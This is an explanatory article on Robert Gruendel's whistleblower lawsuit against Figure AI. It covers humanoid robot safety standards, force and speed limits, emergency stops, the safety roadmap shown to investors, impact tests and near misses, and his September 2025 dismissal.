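# Robert Gruendel's whistleblower lawsuit against Figure AI

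## Figure AI, its robots and how robot safety is measured

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the California robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). In his complaint, the document that opened the lawsuit, he alleges that Figure fired him for warning that its humanoid robots could cause severe injury, and that executives had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and calls the allegations false. No court has tried them. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a digest of a CNBC profile of the company.

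### The company, its robot and the turn to homes

Brett Adcock, who had earlier founded the aircraft company Archer Aviation, started Figure in 2022. The company introduced itself in March 2023 with a rendering of a robot, Figure 01, that did not yet exist (Ackerman, 2023, *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*). The company said then that its purpose was to fill jobs in workplaces short of labour.

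Investors put $70 million into Figure in May 2023. In February 2024 a group that included Jeff Bezos, Microsoft and Nvidia added $675 million, at a valuation of about $2.6 billion. In September 2025 Parkway Venture Capital led a round of more than $1 billion that valued Figure at $39 billion, fifteen times its February 2024 valuation, according to Newsio (2025), which reposted CNBC's first report on the lawsuit. Figure announced that round two weeks after it dismissed Gruendel.

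Most of his allegations concern Figure 02, or F.02, the second-generation robot that the company launched in August 2024. It is about 1.7 metres tall, weighs about 70 kilograms, has six cameras and can carry up to 25 kilograms in its five-fingered hands. By then Figure had tried it on BMW's production line in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to collect data and train it for particular jobs, Martin reported for the chipmaker Nvidia in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*. One job it learned was placing sheet metal parts into fixtures, according to Built In's *Figure AI*. BMW became Figure's first customer. By January 2025 Adcock was planning to ship 100,000 robots within four years, Culverhouse (2025) reported in *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*.

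Figure AI at first worked with OpenAI on the AI models for its robots. In February 2025 it ended that collaboration and announced Helix, its own vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Figure AI described Helix as a "System 1, System 2" model for the robot's whole upper body. System 2, the slower part, is a vision-language model that interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second. System 1 turns that interpretation into movements of the arms, hands and torso 200 times a second. The network learned these movements from about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely, so nobody programs them in advance.

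Helix also changed Figure's target market. Adcock announced in early 2025 that progress with the model would let the company speed up its move into homes, according to Kalil, in *'Skull-Cracking Force'*. By May 2026 he was promising household leases at around $600 a month. This is a large change for a safety engineer, because a factory can train its workers, mark out its floor and keep visitors away, whereas a household has children, pets, clutter and partly hidden objects, a contrast that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit draws in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*.

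Gruendel came to Figure with more than 20 years in robot safety, including work as a principal engineer for safety and compliance at Amazon. Figure offered him a job in August 2024, and after a "soft start" in September he formally began on 7 October 2024 as principal robotic safety engineer, according to Kalil's account of the complaint. Gruendel also calls himself Head of Product Safety in a passage of the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Speaking publicly for Figure in January 2025, he announced an in-house Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety.

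### From fences to force limits

Factories traditionally protected workers from robot arms by putting the arms in cages. If someone opened the gate, the arm stopped. Without a cage, the protection has to come from the robot and its surroundings, and that first requires deciding how hard the robot may hit someone.

The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots working beside people. It sets maximum forces for twelve regions of the body and maximum pressures for 29 points on it. The pressure limits mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. They come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults and noted when it began to hurt. A robot can therefore exceed a limit without injuring anyone, and a measurement of twenty times the pain threshold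 does not by itself show that a robot can break a bone. The experiment included no children, which matters more for robots in homes than for robots in factories.

The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In clamping, which the specification calls quasi-static contact, the robot presses a body part against a fixed object, such as a wall or table, and the force lasts. In a free blow, or transient contact, the body part recoils and the contact ends within about half a second. The specification permits twice as much force in a free blow as in clamping for most of the body, but it permits no free blow to the skull, forehead or face.

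| Body region | Clamping limit (newtons) | Free-blow limit (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | none permitted |
| Face | 65 | none permitted |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 |

Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram, so the clamping limit for the forehead amounts to a 13-kilogram weight resting on it.

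Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the struck body part as a spring. The highest permissible speed is v = F / √(μk), where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region and μ combines the two colliding masses (1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, with m₁ the mass of the body part and m₂ the effective moving mass of the robot). With the specification's values for the chest (40 kilograms and 25 newtons per millimetre), a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at about 0.6 metres per second. For a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre), the same robot may move at about 1.4 metres per second, although the force limit is the same, because the lighter hand is knocked aside. Pressure limits can lower both speeds if the robot has hard edges.

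These calculations are only a starting point. In an impact test, the robot strikes a target with a spring and padding that imitate a region of the body, and sensors record the force and pressure. The best-known allegation in the complaint, that F.02 could fracture a human skull, is based on an impact test from July 2025.

### Sensing people and stopping

A robot that always keeps to 0.6 metres per second is too slow for much factory work. The common remedy is presence sensing, in which laser scanners, cameras or other sensors detect people and the robot slows or stops before anyone comes within reach. The required gap is the distance the person and the robot cover before the robot stops, plus a margin for measurement error. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the sensors take 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another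 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot about 0.3. The gap must therefore be at least 1.1 metres, plus the margin.

This works only if the sensor reliably detects people where the robot operates. In January 2025, Gruendel argued that a presence sensor tested to a laboratory or office standard was not good enough for harsh industrial sites or outdoor use, according to Heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. He now alleges that Figure continued to pursue home use for robots that had no reliable presence sensing, according to Kalil.

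An emergency stop, or E-stop, is a control that brings a machine to a safe state at once, whatever its software is doing. Its red button needs a path to the motors that bypasses the ordinary control program, because that program may be what has failed. Machinery standards allow an emergency stop either to cut power to the motors immediately or to brake the machine under control and cut power once it is at rest.

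Certifying a stop function means showing that it will work when something else has failed. The engineer specifies which signal triggers the stop, which motors it affects, how quickly it must act and what state it must leave the robot in. The required reliability depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability from level a to level e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Reaching it usually takes two separate channels that check each other, so that one broken wire or stuck relay cannot disable the stop. An independent laboratory then reviews the design and the failure calculations, and deliberately introduces faults to test the response. The certificate covers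 that design, and a later change to the hardware or safety software can mean repeating much of the work.

Humanoid makers generally had not reached this point when Gruendel joined Figure. In 2024, Melonee Wise, then at rival Agility Robotics, said that many humanoids had no stop at all and that this broke the safety standard, according to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Wise was describing Agility's competitors, but Heise described the same gap.

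### Why walking makes it harder

Cutting the power makes a robot arm on a pedestal safe because brakes lock its joints, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. A 70-kilogram machine toppling from standing height releases roughly 500 joules, while the free-blow limit for the chest corresponds to less than 2 joules absorbed by the body. Most of the energy would go into the floor, but even a small share is far too much if a person is underneath. The alternative is to have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this relies on its balance system, which may be the part that has failed in an emergency. The components firm Novanta, which takes part in the ISO working group on these machines, treats loss of stability as the central problem in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

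Because a humanoid walks, the danger it poses also moves. Engineers can set up a fixed arm so that it never reaches head height, and aim a scanner at the one side from which people approach. A humanoid can meet a person from any direction, including someone sitting, bending down or lying on the floor. Its arms swing at the height of a child's head or a seated adult's, and ISO/TS 15066 permits no free blow to the head.

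A learned controller also makes safety harder to test. A conventional robot repeats a programmed path, so a tester can measure its speed at every point. The output of a model such as Helix depends on its camera images and instructions, and no test programme can cover every combination. A good demonstration therefore shows little about rare and messy situations, as Koetsier argues. Engineers usually leave the learned model out of the safety case as far as possible and surround it with simpler, certified limits on speed, force and distance that hold whatever the model does. Those limits reduce performance, and for a two-legged robot they still have to include a safe way of stopping.

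### Which standards cover a humanoid

ISO's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Its second part, on installing robots in a workplace, absorbed ISO/TS 15066 and replaced the idea of a collaborative robot with that of a "collaborative application", as the specialist site Humanoid Liability notes. The new wording reflects the fact that an arm that keeps within the force limits is not safe if it is holding a knife.

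But ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, as ISO acknowledged when it proposed a new standard. ISO also noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industry. None of the three standards therefore covered the risks of a robot walking around a factory.

ISO 25785-1 is the standard meant to fill the gap. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, on which the committee's members comment before a wider vote, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta says development began in July 2025 and will take three years, which points to mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027, but Novanta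 is closer to the drafting. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

In June 2026, the standard in force for home robots was still the first edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its final approval phase. It covers physical contact between people and robots, but the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that it sets no limits and proposes no test methods for people and robots acting together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) shows that a separate international standard for household robots, IEC 63682, was out as a draft in January 2026. China is trying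 to move faster, and in August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Such standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had no standards specific to robotics when Gruendel was at Figure. He could get parts of F.02 certified. In January 2025 he announced a plan with an OSHA-recognised laboratory to certify its battery, electrical system and safety control system to industrial standards, according to Kowatek. No finished standard covered the whole machine for falls, blows to the head or the behaviour of a learned controller in someone's home, and the requirements the robot had to meet depended largely on what Figure was willing to set for itself in writing.

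## The safety plan and what investors were shown, October 2024 to summer 2025

Figure's executives told Gruendel that safety was a top priority when they offered him the job in August 2024, according to Kalil's account of the complaint. Gruendel says that in his first week, in October, he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. According to Gizmodo's report on the filing, the only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing.

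Risk assessment comes first in machine safety because the other decisions depend on it. An engineer lists the ways a machine could hurt someone, rates each one and chooses protections to match. Reports of incidents and near misses (events that could have injured someone but did not) show where those ratings were wrong. A young hardware company may well have none of this, and Figure had just hired Gruendel to set it up, so the gaps he describes are weak evidence against the company on their own, and what it did with his proposals matters more.

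Things went well at first. Adcock and Kyle Edelberg, Figure's chief engineer, approved Gruendel's safety roadmap, which listed the features, tests and certifications that each generation of robot would need. The roadmap covered F.02 and two successors, F.03 and F.04, according to *The Perils of Accelerationism*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. That summary is weak evidence for the complaint's details, but the press accounts describe the roadmap only in general terms.

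According to the complaint, the two executives nevertheless "expressed a dislike of written product requirements". Gruendel says he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety and worried him. A written requirement replaces a vague aim, such as "stops quickly", with one that can be tested, such as the robot's arms coming to rest within 0.4 seconds. Start-ups often object that a team redesigning its robot every few months will write many requirements that are out of date before anyone tests them. That is a reasonable argument about the shape of a hand, but a much weaker one about a stop function, because that requirement should outlast most changes to the design.

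Gruendel also alleges that Figure's vice president of commercial said staff would ignore his safety mandates because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". If the vice president said this, it is evidence of how a senior manager expected Adcock to react, but not that Adcock ordered anyone to ignore the mandates. Gruendel links the resistance to Figure's stated values, which included "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless". Bloomberg Law reported his claim that the company dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly. According to Kalil, the filing also alleges that executives blocked some measures because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors.

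### The home roadmap

According to the complaint, Adcock asked Gruendel early in 2025 "what it would take to put Figure robots in the home". That February, Adcock brought the first home trials of Figure 02 forward to 2025, TechCrunch reported in *Figure will start 'alpha testing' its humanoid robot in the home*.

Gruendel worried about the robot's strength and the unpredictability of the AI controlling it. He wrote a second roadmap, for the home, published it inside the company and held a meeting about it. Adcock missed the meeting. Gruendel then sent him a condensed version of the roadmap and says he got no answer.

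The ChatGPT summary lists presence sensing, recognition of people and objects, and slowing or stopping near people among Gruendel's recommendations for homes. These are harder to do in a home than in a factory, where a scanner can treat anything that enters its zone as a person and stop the machine. A robot that did the same in a living room would stand still for much of the day, so it has to tell a child from a cushion reliably enough for someone to certify it. A learned vision system is as hard to certify as Helix itself, for the same reason.

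Gruendel's safety meetings with Adcock also went from weekly to fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, according to Landymore in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*. This is modest evidence on its own. A chief executive in the middle of a large fundraising might drop any weekly meeting, and Gruendel spent only eleven months at Figure, so there can hardly have been more than one or two quarterly meetings. But a move from factories into homes would normally require a safety engineer to spend more time with the person deciding on it.

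### What the two investors saw

Figure began fundraising long before it announced the effort. *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025), an article questioning Adcock's account of the work at BMW, cited a February 2025 report that the company was seeking $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion.

During this process, Gruendel says, Figure asked him to present the safety roadmap to two prospective investors, both of whom later invested, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower who warned that startup's robots could fracture* (2025). The press accounts do not identify the two investors or the person who asked him. Figure named eleven backers when it announced the round but did not say there which of them had seen a safety plan. The ChatGPT summary adds that investors received a white paper on safety along with the roadmap.

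Landymore reported that Gruendel contends the plan contributed to the two investors' decision. Gruendel could know this only if the investors, or colleagues who dealt with them, told him. Investors consider many things before buying into a company at this price, and establishing how much the safety plan influenced them would require their testimony or internal papers.

Edelberg then allegedly "gutted" the roadmap. Landymore quotes the word "unchangeable" as a description of the plan before the cuts, and Kalil writes that Edelberg downgraded commitments that investors had been told were foundational to the robot's development. Neither journalist lists what he removed, so the public account does not show whether he cut something minor, such as a duplicate test, or something likely to trouble an investor, such as the robot's ability to detect people. The cancelled emergency-stop certification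 is more specific, but it was part of a dispute later that summer.

Gruendel says he warned Figure's leaders that the change to the safety plan "could be interpreted as fraudulent". He had presented the plan in person, so he had his own reason to object.

According to Newsio and Gizmodo, Gruendel alleges that he told his superiors how the change might look. Some coverage presents this warning as an accusation. Kalil, for example, writes that the complaint accuses executives of defrauding investors. No investor is a party to the lawsuit, and all three of its claims concern Gruendel's treatment as an employee, as the law firm DDG explained in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

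### When the plan changed

Press accounts are imprecise about when the safety plan was cut. Newsio puts the cut in the same month that the investment round closed, while Kalil puts it after the round closed. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could fracture* (Ngo, 2025) can be read as placing both events in September, when Figure announced the funding.

Edelberg probably cut the safety plan in June or July 2025, or possibly somewhat earlier. Landymore puts the cut before the impact tests of July 2025, and Gizmodo gives the same order. The cut cannot have happened in September, because Figure dismissed Gruendel on Tuesday 2 September, the day after the Labor Day holiday. He would have had to learn of the change, object to it and lose his job in one working day.

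If Newsio is also right that the round closed in the same month, it closed by the end of July, at least six weeks before the public announcement. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025) is dated 16 September. Such a delay would not be unusual, because companies often close a large round in stages, with the first investors signing months before the last, and choose when to announce it. Figure's announcement gives no closing date and refers to more than $1 billion in "committed capital", meaning money that investors have promised but may not yet have fully paid. The "closing" in the complaint could be the end of the whole round or only the date some investors signed.

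"The same month" also doesn't establish whether Edelberg cut the plan before or after the two investors signed, which is the most important thing about the timing for them. If he cut it first, they bought shares relying on a plan that Figure had already abandoned. If they signed first, the plan they saw was still Figure's plan when they bought the shares, unless someone had already decided to drop it.

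### A changed plan or a misleading one

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, applies to shares in private companies as well as public ones. An investor who sued Figure for damages under it would have to prove that the company made a false statement, or made its statements misleading by leaving out a fact, and that the matter was important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. The investor would also have to prove that Figure acted knowingly or recklessly (scienter), and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An investor whose shares have held their value would struggle to prove a loss, even if everything Gruendel says is true.

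Most of a roadmap concerns the future, which makes it harder to show that it was misleading. A statement such as "F.03 will have certified presence sensing" was misleading if, when the company made it, the company did not really intend to fit the sensor or knew of an obstacle that would prevent it from doing so. Dropping the sensor later does not make the statement a lie. Messages between Adcock and Edelberg from before the presentation would therefore be far more useful to an investor than the shortened roadmap. Statements about the present are easier to challenge. If someone told the investors that a laboratory was already testing a feature, and no laboratory was, good intentions would not make the statement any less misleading.

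Courts often dismiss claims that rest on expectations. Alston & Bird (2025) describes a case in the Northern District of California, where Gruendel filed his suit, in which investors said Vicor had misled them about an agreement with a major customer. The court dismissed the claims because Vicor had expressed expectations rather than promised a concrete deal, and because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter. Proskauer's *It's Not All Rocket Science* makes a similar point about young aerospace companies, whose shareholders may take optimism for a promise on which they can sue. Its example is a class action accusing Firefly Aerospace of misleading investors about its readiness before it went public in August 2025.

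A detailed safety plan is more specific than optimism, and the investors had some reason to treat it as a commitment if Figure told them it was "unchangeable." The word adds little to their position if only Gruendel used it, or if it was an internal label they never heard.

The cuts could have an innocent explanation, since engineering plans often change. Figure was developing F.03 while Gruendel was testing F.02, and a chief engineer might sensibly refuse to spend months certifying parts of a machine that the company was about to replace. A sensor might have failed its trials, or a cheaper design might have made a planned feature unnecessary. Edelberg could support such an explanation with records of why each feature was cut and what replaced it. But if the executives disliked written requirements as much as Gruendel says, they may have kept few such records, and the lack of them would be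 poor evidence of dishonesty. The explanation would be harder to believe if the cuts also applied to the later robots meant for homes, where the features were most needed.

### What Figure and Gruendel told the public

During the same months, Gruendel was Figure's public voice on safety. Culverhouse reported that he announced the Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety on LinkedIn in late January 2025. The center was to be at the company's headquarters in Sunnyvale, and Gruendel said it would allow Figure to establish "an industry bar-raising safety validation program".

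Gruendel wrote that the public is often "at the mercy of the technology experts" when judging whether an AI-controlled robot is safe, according to Kowatek. He promised to test the robot's stability at rest and in motion, its detection of people and of "four-legged pets", the behaviour of its AI and its ability to steer clear of people, and to tell customers the results. Since he included pets, he evidently already had homes in mind. He did not list any measurement of how hard the robot could hit someone. Figure also planned quarterly safety reports that would include its failures, as Heise noted.

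The January announcement suggests that Figure had some interest in safety at the time, since a company with none would probably not have let an employee make such a promise on its behalf. That fits Gruendel's account as well as Figure's, because he describes executives who approved his first plan and then lost patience with what it involved.

Gruendel's LinkedIn post of 30 June 2025 is more awkward for him. According to Kalil, he wrote that Figure's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks", and that the company had designed what it believed was "the safest Li-ion battery on the humanoid robot market". Gruendel says Adcock had ignored his home roadmap by then, and Edelberg may already have cut the plan that investors saw. Figure's lawyers could fairly ask Gruendel why he praised the company's approach to risk in the same weeks that he now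 says it was weakening its safety commitments.

The post is much less useful as evidence about the robot. It came before the July impact tests and was about a battery, whose main dangers are fire and electrical faults. Even an excellent battery doesn't prevent a robot from hitting far too hard. The general sentence about priorities reads like ordinary company promotion, which a safety chief with private doubts might well write. It weakens any suggestion that Gruendel considered Figure generally reckless in June, but does little to weaken his later warnings about force.

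The battery work complicates Gruendel's picture of executives who disliked written requirements. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a requirement that the battery emit no flames if a single cell fails catastrophically. Engineers tested this by heating a cell until it failed, and Figure worked with an OSHA-recognised laboratory to develop a suitable standard with 23 primary tests. (The article is inconsistent about whether the battery was already certified or still going through certification.) So Figure could set a strict, testable safety requirement when it chose to. It also had outside reasons to do so for batteries. Transport rules require lithium batteries to pass United Nations tests (UN 38.3) before shipping, whereas no law limited how hard a humanoid could hit a person.

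## The impact tests, the written warnings and the dismissal, July to September 2025

On about 28 July 2025, five weeks before Figure dismissed him, Gruendel tested how hard F.02 could hit. The test date is inferred. Gizmodo reports that he got a raise the day after the test, and Kalil dates the review that came with the raise to 29 July.

According to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and its blows measured twenty times the threshold of pain. Gruendel estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* keeps the distinction between the measurement and the estimate, but Robotics and Automation News reported the estimate as a test result.

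The next day, Figure's vice president of growth told Gruendel that he had received a raise of $10,000 a year. His note praised Gruendel's "consistent effort" and "positive mindset". The raise was probably not a reaction to the test, since companies usually settle pay some time before they tell anyone. It is better evidence of what management thought of his work in late July, and payroll records and the note itself could confirm the raise. But such notes are often routinely warm, and the vice president may not have been the person judging Gruendel's work, since he reported to Adcock, according to the ChatGPT-written summary on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The summary also mentions a 5.2% increase, which it calls a bonus. If that is the same $10,000, his salary was about $192,000 before the raise, and the raise was an ordinary one.

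### Checking the force claim

Pascal's Chatbot Q&As identifies the pain threshold as the one in ISO/TS 15066, whose limit for the forehead is 130 newtons. Twenty times that is 2,600 newtons, roughly the weight of 265 kilograms.

Researchers have struck the heads of cadavers to measure the force needed to fracture a skull. With a flat striker about the size of a large coin, fractures began at about 4,000 newtons on the forehead and about 2,000 newtons on the thinner bone at the side of the head. In other experiments, whole heads fractured at between 4,500 and 14,000 newtons. A blow of 2,600 newtons could therefore fracture the side of a weaker skull, but would probably not fracture a forehead.

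It is also well short of "more than twice" the fracture force, which would be over 4,000 newtons at the side of the head or over 8,000 at the forehead. Gruendel's two statements can therefore be consistent only if he used a limit other than the one for the forehead. ISO/TS 15066 has no free-blow limit for the head, so an engineer who wanted one might have used the limit for another part of the body.

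| Limit used as the pain threshold | Limit (newtons) | Twenty times the limit (newtons) | More than twice the fracture force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, clamping | 65 | 1,300 | No |
| Forehead, clamping | 130 | 2,600 | No |
| Chest or hand, free blow | 280 | 5,600 | At the side of the head only |
| Thigh, free blow | 440 | 8,800 | At the side of the head and the forehead |

Gruendel may also have been comparing pressures. The specification's pressure limit for the middle of the forehead is 130 newtons per square centimetre. Twenty times that pressure, spread evenly over the contact area of a hard knuckle, produces a force of 2,600 newtons if the area is one square centimetre and 7,800 newtons if it is three. The contact area also affects the force needed to break bone, because a small, hard edge can cause a fracture with less total force than a flat surface.

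The force of an impact depends just as much on the target. Suppose F.02's arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms and its hand moves at 5 metres per second. If it hits the specification's model of a head (4.4 kilograms, with a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre), the spring formula gives a force of about 2,800 newtons. If the target is ten times as stiff, the force is about 8,900 newtons. A test against a rigid plate could therefore overstate the force on a real head, although bone under a thin scalp is much stiffer than the model.

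The phrase "super-human speed" allows a rough check of Gruendel's estimate for the side of the skull. An Olympic boxer's fist travels at about 9 metres per second, and the average straight punch lands with about 3,400 newtons on an instrumented dummy head. If F.02's hand moved faster than the boxer's fist, the same 4-kilogram arm would hit the specification's model head with at least 5,000 newtons, which would support Gruendel's estimate. But "super-human" might only mean faster than an ordinary person, or faster than people do the same task.

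Gruendel's basic warning that F.02 could fracture a skull is therefore plausible, even with the lowest sensible reading of a blow to the head. His estimate of more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull is also plausible, but nobody outside the case can check it without knowing which body region he used, how fast the hand was moving, how large the contact area was and what the hand struck. The test data should contain most of this, and an independent engineer could use them to redo the estimate in an afternoon.

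Repeating the test itself would be harder, because Figure had most of its F.02 robots melted down in a steel mill in September 2026, apparently to protect their hardware design. Unless the company kept a working F.02 in its July 2025 condition, anyone assessing the impacts will have to rely on the original measurements.

### What the robot could do and what it was likely to do

An impact test measures how badly a robot could hurt someone, not how likely it is to do so. Ordinary industrial arms can kill a person, and factories use them safely by keeping people out of reach while they are running. F.02's strength would be alarming mainly if people worked close to it and it might hit them unexpectedly.

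It therefore matters whether F.02 could move that way in normal use. Gruendel may have run the arm at its mechanical maximum, with the everyday speed limits switched off. That would be a legitimate worst-case test, but Figure could fairly reply that the robot never moved so fast at work. The strength of that reply depends on what enforced the everyday limit. A certified limiter independent of the main software would make such a blow very unlikely, while a setting inside that software would be much less reassuring because a malfunction could override it. The robot's configuration on the day of the test would show which kind of limit Figure had.

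### The messages to Adcock and Edelberg

After the test, Gruendel messaged Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He says Adcock did not answer. He then asked Edelberg for "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots". Slack's records should show what he wrote and whether Adcock replied there, but not whether the two men discussed it in person.

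The request to Edelberg seems reasonable even if Gruendel's estimate was several times too high. According to Kalil, the complaint describes employees standing close to the robots without the required barriers or training, and without reliable emergency stops. Keeping people back is the simplest protection available, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what a learned controller will do. It is inconvenient for a development team, because engineers who repair or teach a robot often need to be beside it. Figure could have let only those engineers in, with the robots running at low speed.

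Pascal's Chatbot Q&As adds that the approved risk assessment for homes did not take account of the new impact data. If the complaint does allege this, it is one of the easier points to check, by comparing the assessment's last revision with the test results. A delay of a few days in updating the assessment would mean little, but if Figure went on using the outdated version through August, that would support Gruendel's account.

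Reports disagree about when Gruendel gave the warnings. Landymore places them in September, days before the dismissal, and Robotics and Automation News also gives September. But Figure dismissed him on 2 September, which leaves almost no time for them in that month. The law firm DDG writes that his most detailed written warnings came only a few days before he lost his job, which would put them in late August. Those warnings concerned the robot's force and the end of the safety certification work. The accounts fit together best if he sent a first round of messages soon after the test and a fuller set about a month later.

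### Near misses and the refrigerator

Gruendel also worried that near misses were going unrecorded. He created a survey in which employees could anonymously report injuries, near misses and other safety problems. Landymore reports that some employees took their concerns directly to him instead. The survey responses, if Figure kept them, would show whether other people were worried before the lawsuit. Evidence of what employees told him in conversation depends on his memory and theirs.

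In the best-known near miss, according to the complaint, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee was standing next to the robot. The blow narrowly missed the employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Robotics and Automation News gave the depth as three quarters of an inch and credited Futurism, which published Landymore's article. But Landymore wrote a quarter of an inch, as did Gizmodo, which quotes the complaint directly, so the larger figure is almost certainly a copying mistake.

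The gash is weak evidence of the robot's strength, since a person with a hammer could do the same damage. The steel on a refrigerator door is usually less than a millimetre thick, with foam behind it, so the robot must have pushed in or torn a thin sheet rather than cut through 6 millimetres of solid metal. DDG calls the damage a deep dent.

The incident is much more important as evidence of how likely an injury is. If the account is accurate, a robot threw an unintended punch while a person stood beside it, which is how an impact like the one measured in July could injure someone. Kalil mentions another incident, in which a robot came within two feet (about 60 centimetres) of kicking someone in the head. That is a wider miss, but a kick anywhere near a person's head is a serious failure for a 70-kilogram machine.

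Pascal's Chatbot Q&As dates the punch to July, while Gizmodo gives no date but describes it after the messages to Adcock and Edelberg. If the punch came before the test, it may have been one of the reasons for testing. Otherwise, an employee was standing next to a robot even after Figure had received a written request to keep people away from them.

Two near misses are hard to interpret without knowing how long the robots had been running. Two in a hundred hours would be appalling, but two in many thousands of hours might be typical of experimental machines, though still a good reason to move people back. With incident records, Figure could have worked out the rate. Figure can cite its 11-month deployment of F.02 at BMW's plant, which it announced as complete in November 2025, and press accounts of the complaint describe no injuries there or elsewhere. However, safety on a production line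 that keeps people out of the robot's reach is weak evidence of safety in a development lab where they stand beside it.

The damaged door, or a photograph of it, would confirm that something hit the refrigerator. The robot's logs could show what its motors did and whether the software commanded the punch, and footage from its six cameras might show where the employee was. Without footage, the claim that the punch "narrowly" missed the employee depends on what the witnesses remember.

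### The emergency stop and the removed feature

Gruendel put much of his effort that summer into an emergency stop to protect people working around the robots. Figure at first cooperated and then more or less abandoned the project, according to Gizmodo's account of the filing. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reports that Figure cancelled it at the request of engineering leadership.

The accounts differ on what Figure gave up. Gizmodo describes an attempt to add a stop button to the robots' workplace, while Kalil says Figure removed or downgraded the certification of an emergency stop. A robot can have a stop button without certification, so Figure may have had one that usually worked but wasn't proven to work in an emergency.

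Figure may have had a business reason to stop the work, since it introduced F.03 on 9 October 2025, five weeks after it dismissed Gruendel. That is a fair argument against spending money on a certificate for F.02's customers, but it applies less well to Figure's own staff, who were working beside F.02 that summer. A cheaper measure, such as an independently wired power cut-off for the test area, could have protected them in the meantime. The dispute should be well documented, since a certification project normally involves a laboratory, a quotation and a test plan, and somebody had to tell the laboratory to stop.

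In August, Gruendel discovered that Figure had also removed a safety feature from F.02 because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it. The safety team had not approved the removal, according to DDG. Landymore identifies the engineer as Edelberg, but calls him the "principal engineer" there and chief engineer earlier in the article. Kalil mentions only an engineer, so it may have been someone else.

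The press accounts do not name the feature, so it is unclear how serious its removal was. Removing a warning light would matter little if the robot had another one, whereas removing padding from a hard edge could greatly increase the pressure of a blow. Either way, a company with a working safety process would not let an engineer remove the feature because of how it looked without asking the head of product safety. Figure's design files should show what it removed and when, but the reason is harder to prove unless the engineer wrote it down.

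### The dismissal on 2 September

Gruendel's authority began to shrink in mid-August, according to Gizmodo. The vice president of growth dismissed him on 2 September, five weeks after praising him and telling him about his raise. Gruendel claims that the dismissal was abrupt and came days after he had raised safety concerns with executives, Bloomberg Law reports.

According to Kalil, Figure told Gruendel that day that it was dismissing him because of a "change in business direction". Figure's best-known change of direction that year was its move into homes, which gave it more safety work to do. The explanation would make more sense if the company had been closing a product line or handing its safety work to an outside laboratory. Figure later gave the press a different reason, saying that it had fired him for poor performance.

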